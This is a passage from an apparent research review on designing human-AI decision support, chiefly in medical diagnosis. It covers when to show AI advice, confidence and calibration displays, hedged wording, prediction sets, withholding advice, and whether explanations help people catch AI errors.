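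Cabitza and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that doctors who answer first become attached to their answer, while doctors who see the AI's answer first treat it as a first impression and then examine the case more carefully. The experiments did not test this explanation. The researchers still encourage organisations to have staff answer first for a period when they introduce an AI, and again at intervals afterwards, because only unaided first answers can show whether staff are losing skill or following wrong advice.

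### Hiding the advice from the first reader

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared the protocols across four medical tasks. Besides the knee scans and ECGs, it included X-rays of possible spinal fractures, read by 16 orthopaedists, and short endoscopy videos, seen by 256 specialists and trainees.

| Protocol | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
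| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first | 84% | **82%** | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Hidden advice | **87%** | 63% | **89%** | **85%** |

Hidden advice did best in three of the four tasks, but it was compared with AI-first advice in only one of those three. On the spine X-rays, its one-point lead over human-first was not significant. The ECG experiment appears to be the one from 2023, so its result in favour of AI-first should be counted only once. The researchers simulated the hidden protocol from recorded answers instead of having people work under it. They drew one participant's answer at random, compared it with the AI's and, if the two differed, used another participant's answer to decide.

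A formula from the paper helps to explain the pattern. If everyone's mistakes are independent, it reduces to:

accuracy with hidden advice = share of cases where the first reader and the AI are both right + (share where they disagree × the second reader's accuracy)

For 100 knee scans, the first radiologist and the AI would both be right on 61, disagree on 34 and both be wrong on 5. A second radiologist with 76% accuracy, who has no earlier answer to defend and has not seen the AI's, would settle 26 of the 34 disagreements correctly. That makes 87 correct in total, which matches the simulation. Under the human-first protocol, the first radiologist has to settle the disagreements, and the measured score of 77% implies that they got only about 16 of the 34 right.

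The advantage may be smaller than this suggests. The 2025 knee experiment closely resembles the 2023 one, in which human-first readers scored 84% to 85% without heat maps. If the later figure of 77% includes readings with heat maps, the heat maps may have lowered it.

The formula also explains why the hidden protocol scored 63% on ECGs, less than the AI alone. Those readers were right only 54% of the time, so having a second reader settle a disagreement was little better than chance. An organisation should therefore use this protocol only if its second readers are good at the task without help.

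Part of the benefit comes from bringing in another person, which the other protocols do not do. The first reader agreed with the AI in 61% to 74% of cases, depending on the task, so the hidden protocol would need 26 to 39 extra readings per 100 cases. Under the same assumption of independence, a panel of two radiologists, with a third to break ties, would score about 86% on the knee scans but would need about 236 readings per 100 scans, compared with 132 for the hidden protocol.

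The formula is probably optimistic because mistakes are rarely independent in practice. When the first reader and the AI make the same mistake, the protocol accepts it without calling anyone else. For endoscopy, the formula predicted 89% and the simulation gave 85%.

The rule for settling disagreements matters too. *Validating Kasparov’s Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis* (Papale, Lopiano and colleagues, 2025) simulated several rules, using 16 radiologists' readings of 18 X-rays and an AI that was right 89% of the time. Calling a third reader and taking a majority vote gave 82% accuracy, which was worse than using the AI alone. Rules that gave more weight to the more accurate or more confident readers reached 91% to 92%. The researchers seem to have measured each reader's accuracy on the same 18 X-rays, which would make those rules look better than they are, but a simple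 vote is clearly a poor choice when one voter is much more accurate than the others.

### Why the results conflict

Like other kinds of friction, having to answer first, ask or wait tends to make people accept less right advice as well as less wrong advice, so the result depends partly on how often the AI is right. In the veterinary study, answering first lowered accuracy by about two points when the AI was right and raised it by about four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, answering first would be more accurate overall only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right 94% of the time. In the meal experiment, forcing functions lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when it was wrong, so they would break even with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the designs were almost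 equally accurate overall. The same protocol can therefore help with one system and do harm with another, though these break-even points are rough, since people might behave differently with a better or worse AI.

It also matters how accurate the people are. The ECG readers were much less accurate than the AI, so they lost a lot of accuracy by sticking to their first answers. On the spine X-rays, the orthopaedists and the AI were about equally accurate, and human-first advice raised accuracy from 79% to 88%. The orthopaedists must have made different mistakes from the AI and been fairly good at recognising which answer was right. When people can't recognise the right answer, changing the order mainly changes which mistakes they make.

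The studies conflict less when compared on the same measure. Human-first looks best when researchers count how often people accept wrong advice. None of the direct comparisons above found that it significantly improved overall accuracy over AI-first, although *Who Goes First?* cites an earlier experiment with laypeople in which answering first brought a marginal gain. An organisation may still have good reasons to choose human-first, for example if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a correction, or if it needs people's first answers to measure reliance, but it should not assume that decisions will become more accurate.

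### Advice from language models

Most of these experiments used an AI that gave a short answer about an image. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with a language model that searches the medical literature, using 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders, many of them very rare. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 57% of the cases. Working alone, junior specialists were right in 35% and residents in 23%.

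Five junior specialists diagnosed each case and then reviewed the AI's output (serial advice, or human-first). Another three junior specialists and three residents saw the output from the start (concurrent advice, or AI-first). Individual scores ranged from 48% to 56% in the serial group. In the concurrent group, they ranged from 45% to 60% for the specialists and from 49% to 62% for the residents. Both orders helped a great deal, and neither led to clearly higher accuracy.

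Doctors who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI more than those who had its advice from the start, the reverse of the pattern among the veterinary radiologists. Their results correlated with the AI's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the other group. Huang and colleagues suggest that late advice pulls doctors towards the AI's view, while early advice gives them more possibilities to consider. Another explanation is that doctors who had already struggled with a rare disease knew they were guessing and had good reason to defer. The groups were small and differed in experience, and the paper describes no random assignment. Even so, designers can't assume that having users answer first will prevent deference when the cases are beyond the users' knowledge.

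In a live consultation, advice can affect which questions the doctor asks as well as the final diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer, or six minutes instead of five and a half.

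The assistant also produced diagnoses in the other 120 consultations, but the doctors did not see them. This let the researchers estimate how often doctors would make the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its advice. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the advice on screen and in 19 of 47 (40%) with it hidden. The difference could be due to chance.

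The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where it fell by 8. This pattern is weak evidence for showing advice only on difficult cases, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the unaided doctors in the same experiment had done. A case that those doctors happened to get right would count as easy, and the assistant would then look harmful by comparison. The trial compared advice with no advice, so it cannot show whether doctors should form their own view first. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

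### Matching the order to the task

An organisation can vary the order from case to case. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also annoy users less. The organisation could also show advice immediately in most cases but require staff to answer first in a random sample, so that it can keep measuring their unaided accuracy.

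The table lists the conditions that suit each protocol. The evidence is most limited for advice given on request or after a delay, and the warning signs are partly a matter of judgement.

| When the person sees the advice | Conditions that suit it | Cost in time | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The AI is clearly more accurate than its users, or tests show that users can spot its mistakes | One decision per case | Users do much worse than unaided colleagues when the AI is wrong; their wrong overrides outnumber their right ones |
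| After a first answer | The person and the AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes; accepting wrong advice is especially harmful | Two decisions per case, though the veterinary radiologists took no longer | Users almost never change a first answer, even when the AI is right; or they enter a token answer and then copy the AI |
| On request | Users can do most cases alone and know when they need help | Little, if users ask only when unsure | Users do not ask in the cases they get wrong; or they ask before looking at the case |
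| After a delay | There are few cases, and users can work on each one while they wait | The wait times the number of cases: 30 seconds on 200 cases is 100 minutes | Users do something else during the wait and accept the advice as soon as it appears |
| Never, but a disagreement brings in a second person | Second readers are accurate without help, and mistakes are costly enough to justify paying them | One extra reading per disagreement, or 26 to 39 per 100 cases in the four medical tasks | Second readers settle disagreements little better than chance; spot checks find mistakes that the first reader and the AI share |

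## Showing how far the advice can be trusted

No matter when the advice appears, people can tell right advice from wrong only if they can see something that distinguishes the two. The case itself may provide this. If it doesn't, the interface can help by showing how reliable the AI is. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft, treats this as a basic task for designers. The first two of its 18 recommendations are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.

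"How well" can take several forms. The table gives invented examples for a program that looks for fractures.

| What the screen shows | Example | What the doctor learns about this X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Right on 87% of X-rays" | Nothing beyond the average |
| Accuracy on this type of case | "Right on 74% of foot X-rays in children under ten" | Whether the program struggles with X-rays like it |
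| Confidence in this answer | "Fracture: 62%" | How likely the answer is to be right, if the figure is sound |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but this may be a fracture" | The same, less precisely |
| A set of possible answers | "Fracture or healthy growth plate" | Which alternatives are still open |
| No answer | "No assessment of this X-ray" | That the doctor has to read it alone |

Overall accuracy is the easiest figure to obtain. Showing it to people can correct how often they follow the AI, but it can't help them choose which advice to reject, because it is the same for every case. Accuracy for each type of case does help, but measuring it requires enough test cases of each type. For example, an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 cases could be off by ten points.

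### Calibration

An AI is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 65 are right, the AI is overconfident.

A calibrated confidence figure can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the figure which 20 answers are likely to be wrong. Now suppose it reports 96% for half the cases and gets 48 of those 50 right, and reports 64% for the other half and gets 32 right. It is still calibrated and still right 80 times, but 18 of the 20 mistakes are now in the half with the lower figure, so a reviewer can look there first. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for how well confidence figures separate correct answers from mistakes.

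The confidence figures that language models give when asked are often too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, where users most need a warning, and somewhat underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models estimated the age at which a person would die and the chance that the estimate was close. For the narrowest margin, the chance they stated averaged 34%, compared with about 10% according to official life tables.

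More recent models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions and graded each with a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who guessed among the four options and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Two models scored 0.103, but five did worse than the guesser would. The worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's newest at the time, so an organisation can't assume that an update will improve the confidence figures its staff see. The Brier score reflects accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so it is a fair test of a confidence display as a whole but a poor way to find out what is wrong with it.

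A model's stated confidence can be unreliable partly because it doesn't reflect the information the model holds about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence. The researchers made stated confidence more accurate by adjusting the model so that it followed the well-calibrated signal. This requires access to the model's internals, which most organisations that buy AI don't have.

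An organisation can check the AI's stated confidence by recording it on cases with known answers and counting how many answers at each level were right. A hundred answers given at 80% confidence are enough to detect a large error but not a small one, because even if the 80% figure is accurate, chance could put the number of right answers anywhere from about 72 to 88.

### What users think the AI knows

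Most chatbots show no confidence figure, so users judge reliability from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how badly this works. They asked 301 people to read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probability, hidden from users, that the model had assigned to each answer.

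When one answer was right and another wrong, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

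The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were noticeably better. This only simulated a system whose wording is consistently informative, since no participant used one. Regular users of such a system might learn to take its statements of uncertainty more seriously.

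Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their choices more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is useful only to someone who can act on it, for example by working out the answer, looking it up or asking a colleague.

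### Hedged wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave people that chance. In their study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

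| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Gave the right answer | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. People in the first-person group said they searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of other answers, so some of them acted on the doubt. This group was also less willing to use the system again. People with no AI still did at least as well as any other group.

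The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was wrong. Hedging still helped because people were relying too much on an AI that was wrong half the time, so any reason for doubt would have been useful. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would do more harm than good with an AI that was right more than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15 when it was wrong, which puts the limit at about 57%. These rough estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why hedging the doubtful answers is better than putting a standard disclaimer on every answer.

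Exact phrasing also affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on one 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although few writers would intend a difference. A designer who wants users to distinguish 60% confidence from 80% should probably show the number too.

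### A traffic light for doctors

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display that combined general and case-specific warnings. They gave 72 physicians, all with training in AI, six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. As in their 2025 trial, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. In a new comparison, one group saw the recommendations alone, and the other also saw two cues.

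The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a numerical rating of the recommendation with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

- **Red:** the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
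- **Orange:** the average is above that level but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models are 100% confident.

Reviewers scored each physician's diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for a display that requires no extra work from the user, though the true gain could be very small.

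The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the cues helped only in the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. But the cues may also have encouraged physicians to use the sound recommendations. Reasoning scores are also an indirect measure of over-reliance, because a physician can accept a wrong diagnosis and still earn marks for listing the evidence well.

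With only two groups, the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light. It also can't show that physicians benefited from the information in the light, because a coloured warning might make people more careful whatever it is based on, as the random hedges did. To find out, researchers would need one group that saw only the accuracy figure and another whose lights had no connection with the quality of the advice.

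### When the checking models share the error

A traffic light of this kind depends on the checking models detecting the mistake. The planted errors were probably easier to detect than those in practice, because the models had not made them themselves. When GPT-5.1 gets a case wrong unprompted, one of the three raters is the same model and may well accept its own reasoning.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 95% and the third rates it at 60%, the average is 83% and the light is red. But if the third model makes the same mistake and also rates it at 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for many correct recommendations. The physician then has what looks like independent support for a wrong answer.

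Multiplying the three models' error rates would be as misleading as it is for a human reviewer, because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to share wrong answers, as were more accurate models. Buying models from different developers therefore helps, but the problem may get worse as models improve.

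Different models can also make the same error repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample was small and the overlap was not statistically significant.

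An average rating can also hide one model's disagreement. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, so a warning based on the lowest rating might catch errors that the average misses, but it would also raise more false alarms. A designer can compare the two warnings by running both on mistakes the AI has made and counting how many turn the light red.

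### Offering a set of answers

An AI that is unsure can offer several answers instead of one. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the set so that it contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure, which works for any AI that gives a probability to each possible answer. For the fracture program, it might go like this:

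1. Collect 99 past X-rays with known findings that the program did not train on.
2. For each one, note the probability that the program gave to the true finding.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Say it is 15%.
4. For each new X-ray, show every finding to which the program gives at least 15%.

The table shows two new X-rays, with the findings that the doctor would see in bold.

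| Possible finding | First X-ray | Second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| New fracture | **90%** | **45%** |
| Healthy growth plate | 6% | **35%** |
| Old injury | 3% | **16%** |
| Nothing unusual | 1% | 4% |

The method works because a new X-ray is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case its true finding meets the 15% threshold. The program's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to hold, but poor ones make the sets larger.

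The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a new scanner or a different group of patients can break it. It is also an average over all cases. If a fifth of injuries were rare, sets that contained the right answer for 97% of common injuries and only 62% of rare ones would still reach 90% overall. Doctors who trusted the 90% would be misled about the rare injuries, where they most needed help.

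Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets with 450 people on three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. People worked without help, with the AI's top three answers, or with a conformal set that contained the correct answer about as often as the top three did. In every task, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three. For the comments, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with the top three.

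The AI's first choice was right on 67% of the comments, so people would have been more accurate if they had copied it. They couldn't, because the researchers did not show which answer the AI ranked as most likely. The AI alone was also more accurate than people with sets at classifying names, but not at naming objects. Most of the benefit came when the set contained a single answer. Such a set is confident advice, and when it is wrong it encourages over-reliance as other confident advice does.

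The experiment did not compare sets with the obvious alternative, a single answer with a confidence figure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has defined the best way for a person to use a set. Someone with calibrated probabilities can weigh them against the harm of each mistake, but a set of three answers doesn't show whether one is far more likely than the others.

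### Letting the user set the rules

A person who consults a chatbot often goes back and forth with it, and each reply may change what the person says next. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend prediction sets to such conversations. In each round, the person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI replies with its own. The user decides in advance how often the AI may break each of two rules:

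- **Counterfactual harm:** if the person's set contains the right answer, the AI's set should not leave it out.
- **Complementarity:** if the person's set lacks the right answer, the AI's set should supply it.

The user can also decide when a rule applies. For example, the rule might protect any answer the person has proposed once, or only one the person has kept for two rounds.

The AI can't know which answers are right during the conversation, so it uses two thresholds, one for answers the person has proposed and one for the rest. A higher threshold lets more answers into the set. After each case, the software learns the right answer and adjusts:

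new threshold = old threshold + step size × (1 if the AI broke the rule, otherwise 0, − permitted rate)

If the result is negative, the software sets it to zero. Suppose the permitted rate of counterfactual harm is 5% and the step size is 0.1. The threshold then rises by 0.095 each time the AI drops a right answer and falls by 0.005 each time it doesn't. One rise therefore offsets 19 falls, which holds the long-run rate at one in 20. Noorani and colleagues prove that this works however the person behaves, but the guarantee is weaker at first. With these settings, it allows a rate of up to 16% over the first 100 cases and about 6% over the first 1,000.

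In a test of the method, 50 people estimated the number of shapes in a picture after seeing it for one second. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's set of numbers, looked at the picture again briefly and revised the range. With a 5% limit on counterfactual harm, people whose first range included the right number abandoned it 5% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35% of the time when it did not. People lost right answers more often with a 30% limit. Those whose first range missed the right number found it 36% of the time when the AI's set included it and 6% of the time when it did not.

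The method limits the AI's mistakes, but people's decisions improve only to the extent that they follow the AI. To avoid dropping right answers, the AI must keep more of the person's suggestions, including wrong ones, and a set that keeps everything gives the person no information. The permitted rates are shares of all cases, so if the person starts out right in half of them, a 5% limit lets the AI drop one right answer in ten. The software also needs a fixed list of possible answers and must receive the right answer after every case. That is realistic for sorting invoices, but less so for medicine, where the right answer may not be known for months.

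### Giving no answer

An AI can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low, so that people can't over-rely on it. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues became less accurate when they saw the AI's uncertain estimates. But withholding uncertain advice also removes a lot of good advice, because confidence figures don't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has to discard more than half its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

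For 100 questions, the model then shows about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones. It withholds the other 61, of which 38 would have been right and 23 wrong. This policy yields more right answers than accepting everything only if people working alone get more than 38 of those 61 right. They may not, since in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people without help did worst on the cases for which the AI produced its largest sets.

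The designer should therefore choose the cut-off by comparing people's unaided accuracy with the AI's on the cases where it would withhold advice, not by the AI's error rate alone. If a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay, the AI can pass those cases to a specialist instead of leaving the user to decide without advice. The screen must also make clear that the AI has withheld its advice.

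## Giving explanations and evidence that people can check

A confidence figure can help a doctor decide which answers to doubt, but the doctor still has to find out whether a doubtful answer is wrong. Designers often attach an explanation to the advice, hoping that users will notice when it makes no sense. This works only if using the explanation to check the answer is easier for users than working it out themselves.

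### Explanations that mostly produced agreement

When an AI alone does better than people who have its advice, anything that makes those people agree with it more often will tend to raise their score. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this problem in all eight earlier experiments they listed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* It weakens a defence of explanations that many researchers once gave, which relied on experiments in which people decided better with an AI's advice and reasons than they did alone.

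Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions.

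Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

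Better explanations did not solve the problem. When a researcher, rather than the software, chose the most convincing phrases, accuracy hardly changed. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same concise style. Readers therefore saw a plausible argument for whatever the AI chose, much as chatbot users do today.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights supporting its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, and participants learned after every review whether their answer was correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught people to rely on it less.

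The researchers also tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain advice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve. Some may have become suspicious of a wrong answer without being able to work out the right one.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) attributes these disappointing results to how people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. Reading an argument about a law-school question takes about as much thought as answering the question, so the argument saves the user little effort. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

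In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path marked on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The marked path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. People could find the exit of a small maze themselves almost as quickly as they could follow the marked path, whereas in a large maze following it saved them a long search.

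The form of the explanation also mattered. Another group got the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong exits more often than people who saw the marked path, and about as often as people who got no explanation.

In the version that made errors most obvious, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. The color change also relied on information about where the AI had gone wrong, which a real system usually lacks. Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a visible flaw, but a language model can give a wrong answer with no visible flaw in its reasoning.

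### Checking the answer or following the reasoning

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help a person and an AI together do better than either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that understanding how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

A marked path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The reason a language model gives for a diagnosis may not prove that the diagnosis is right. For example, a model might write, "A dark line crosses the bone near the ankle, the child fell yesterday and the foot is swollen, so this is a fracture." The doctor can confirm every statement about the child and still not know whether the bone is broken, because a healthy growth plate also looks like a dark line and a sprain also causes swelling.

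Fok and Weld call failures like the one in the diagnosis example "plausible but wrong". An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, leading the user to reject both. A user who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

If users could verify every answer perfectly, they would accept the AI's right answers and do the remaining cases themselves:

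accuracy together = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time, yet it raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the person 70%, the person's accuracy would rise to 94%. It would be lower in practice, because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI and because checking takes effort and sometimes fails.

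Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation did not allow this in the other 24, and the combination did better than either alone in only three. In those three, it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. The five results with verifiable explanations also all came from puzzles or questions with definite answers, which people may find easier to check for other reasons.

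An accurate account of the AI's reasoning can mislead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects what the model did (faithfulness), whether it makes sense to people (plausibility) and whether it helps them do their task (utility). Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise that influenced it. The highlights are faithful, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, and a user who reads only the highlights will miss this. Faithful explanations are still useful to engineers looking for faults in a model, but a user judging a single answer needs to see any evidence that it is wrong.

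### Showing part of an explanation, or drawing it

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), people relied least on wrong suggestions when they saw a full explanation. Partial explanations, which are intended to make people engage by leaving something out, also reduced this reliance compared with no explanation. In the study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with a suggested solution. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from explanations.

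The study proposes using partial explanations in fields such as medical diagnosis. But full explanations worked better, so its results give designers little reason to withhold part of an explanation that users can check. Partial explanations may be more useful where full ones would persuade people without helping them check the advice, but neither of the study's tasks tested this.

Designers can also change an explanation's format. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, showed 204 people a language model's reasoning either as text or as a diagram linking its premises, objections and conclusion. For verbal problems, the diagrams helped people match their trust to whether the AI was right, especially on hard questions, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying than text. For visual problems, the diagrams made people worse at matching their trust to the AI's correctness,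 but people found them more engaging and helpful. People preferred the less effective format in both cases, so designers who choose a format by asking users which they like may pick the wrong one.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, which came with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

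| What the radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

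The ranges cover both correct and incorrect AI explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

The last column supports that conclusion less than the overall gain suggests. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They did better partly because they accepted more correct advice, and partly because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had made its diagnoses more accurate. The 30% figure also comes from only the four cases that GPT-4 got wrong in this format.

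The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the better advice. When they adjusted for whether the AI was right, the results still favoured step-by-step reasoning. They also looked at only the cases where the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced synergy.

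Designers may not be able to keep people's minds open by showing them several options. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its first choice most of the time, even when that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel that nothing is missing. The radiologists may also have treated the ranking as a recommendation.

### Putting the evidence within reach

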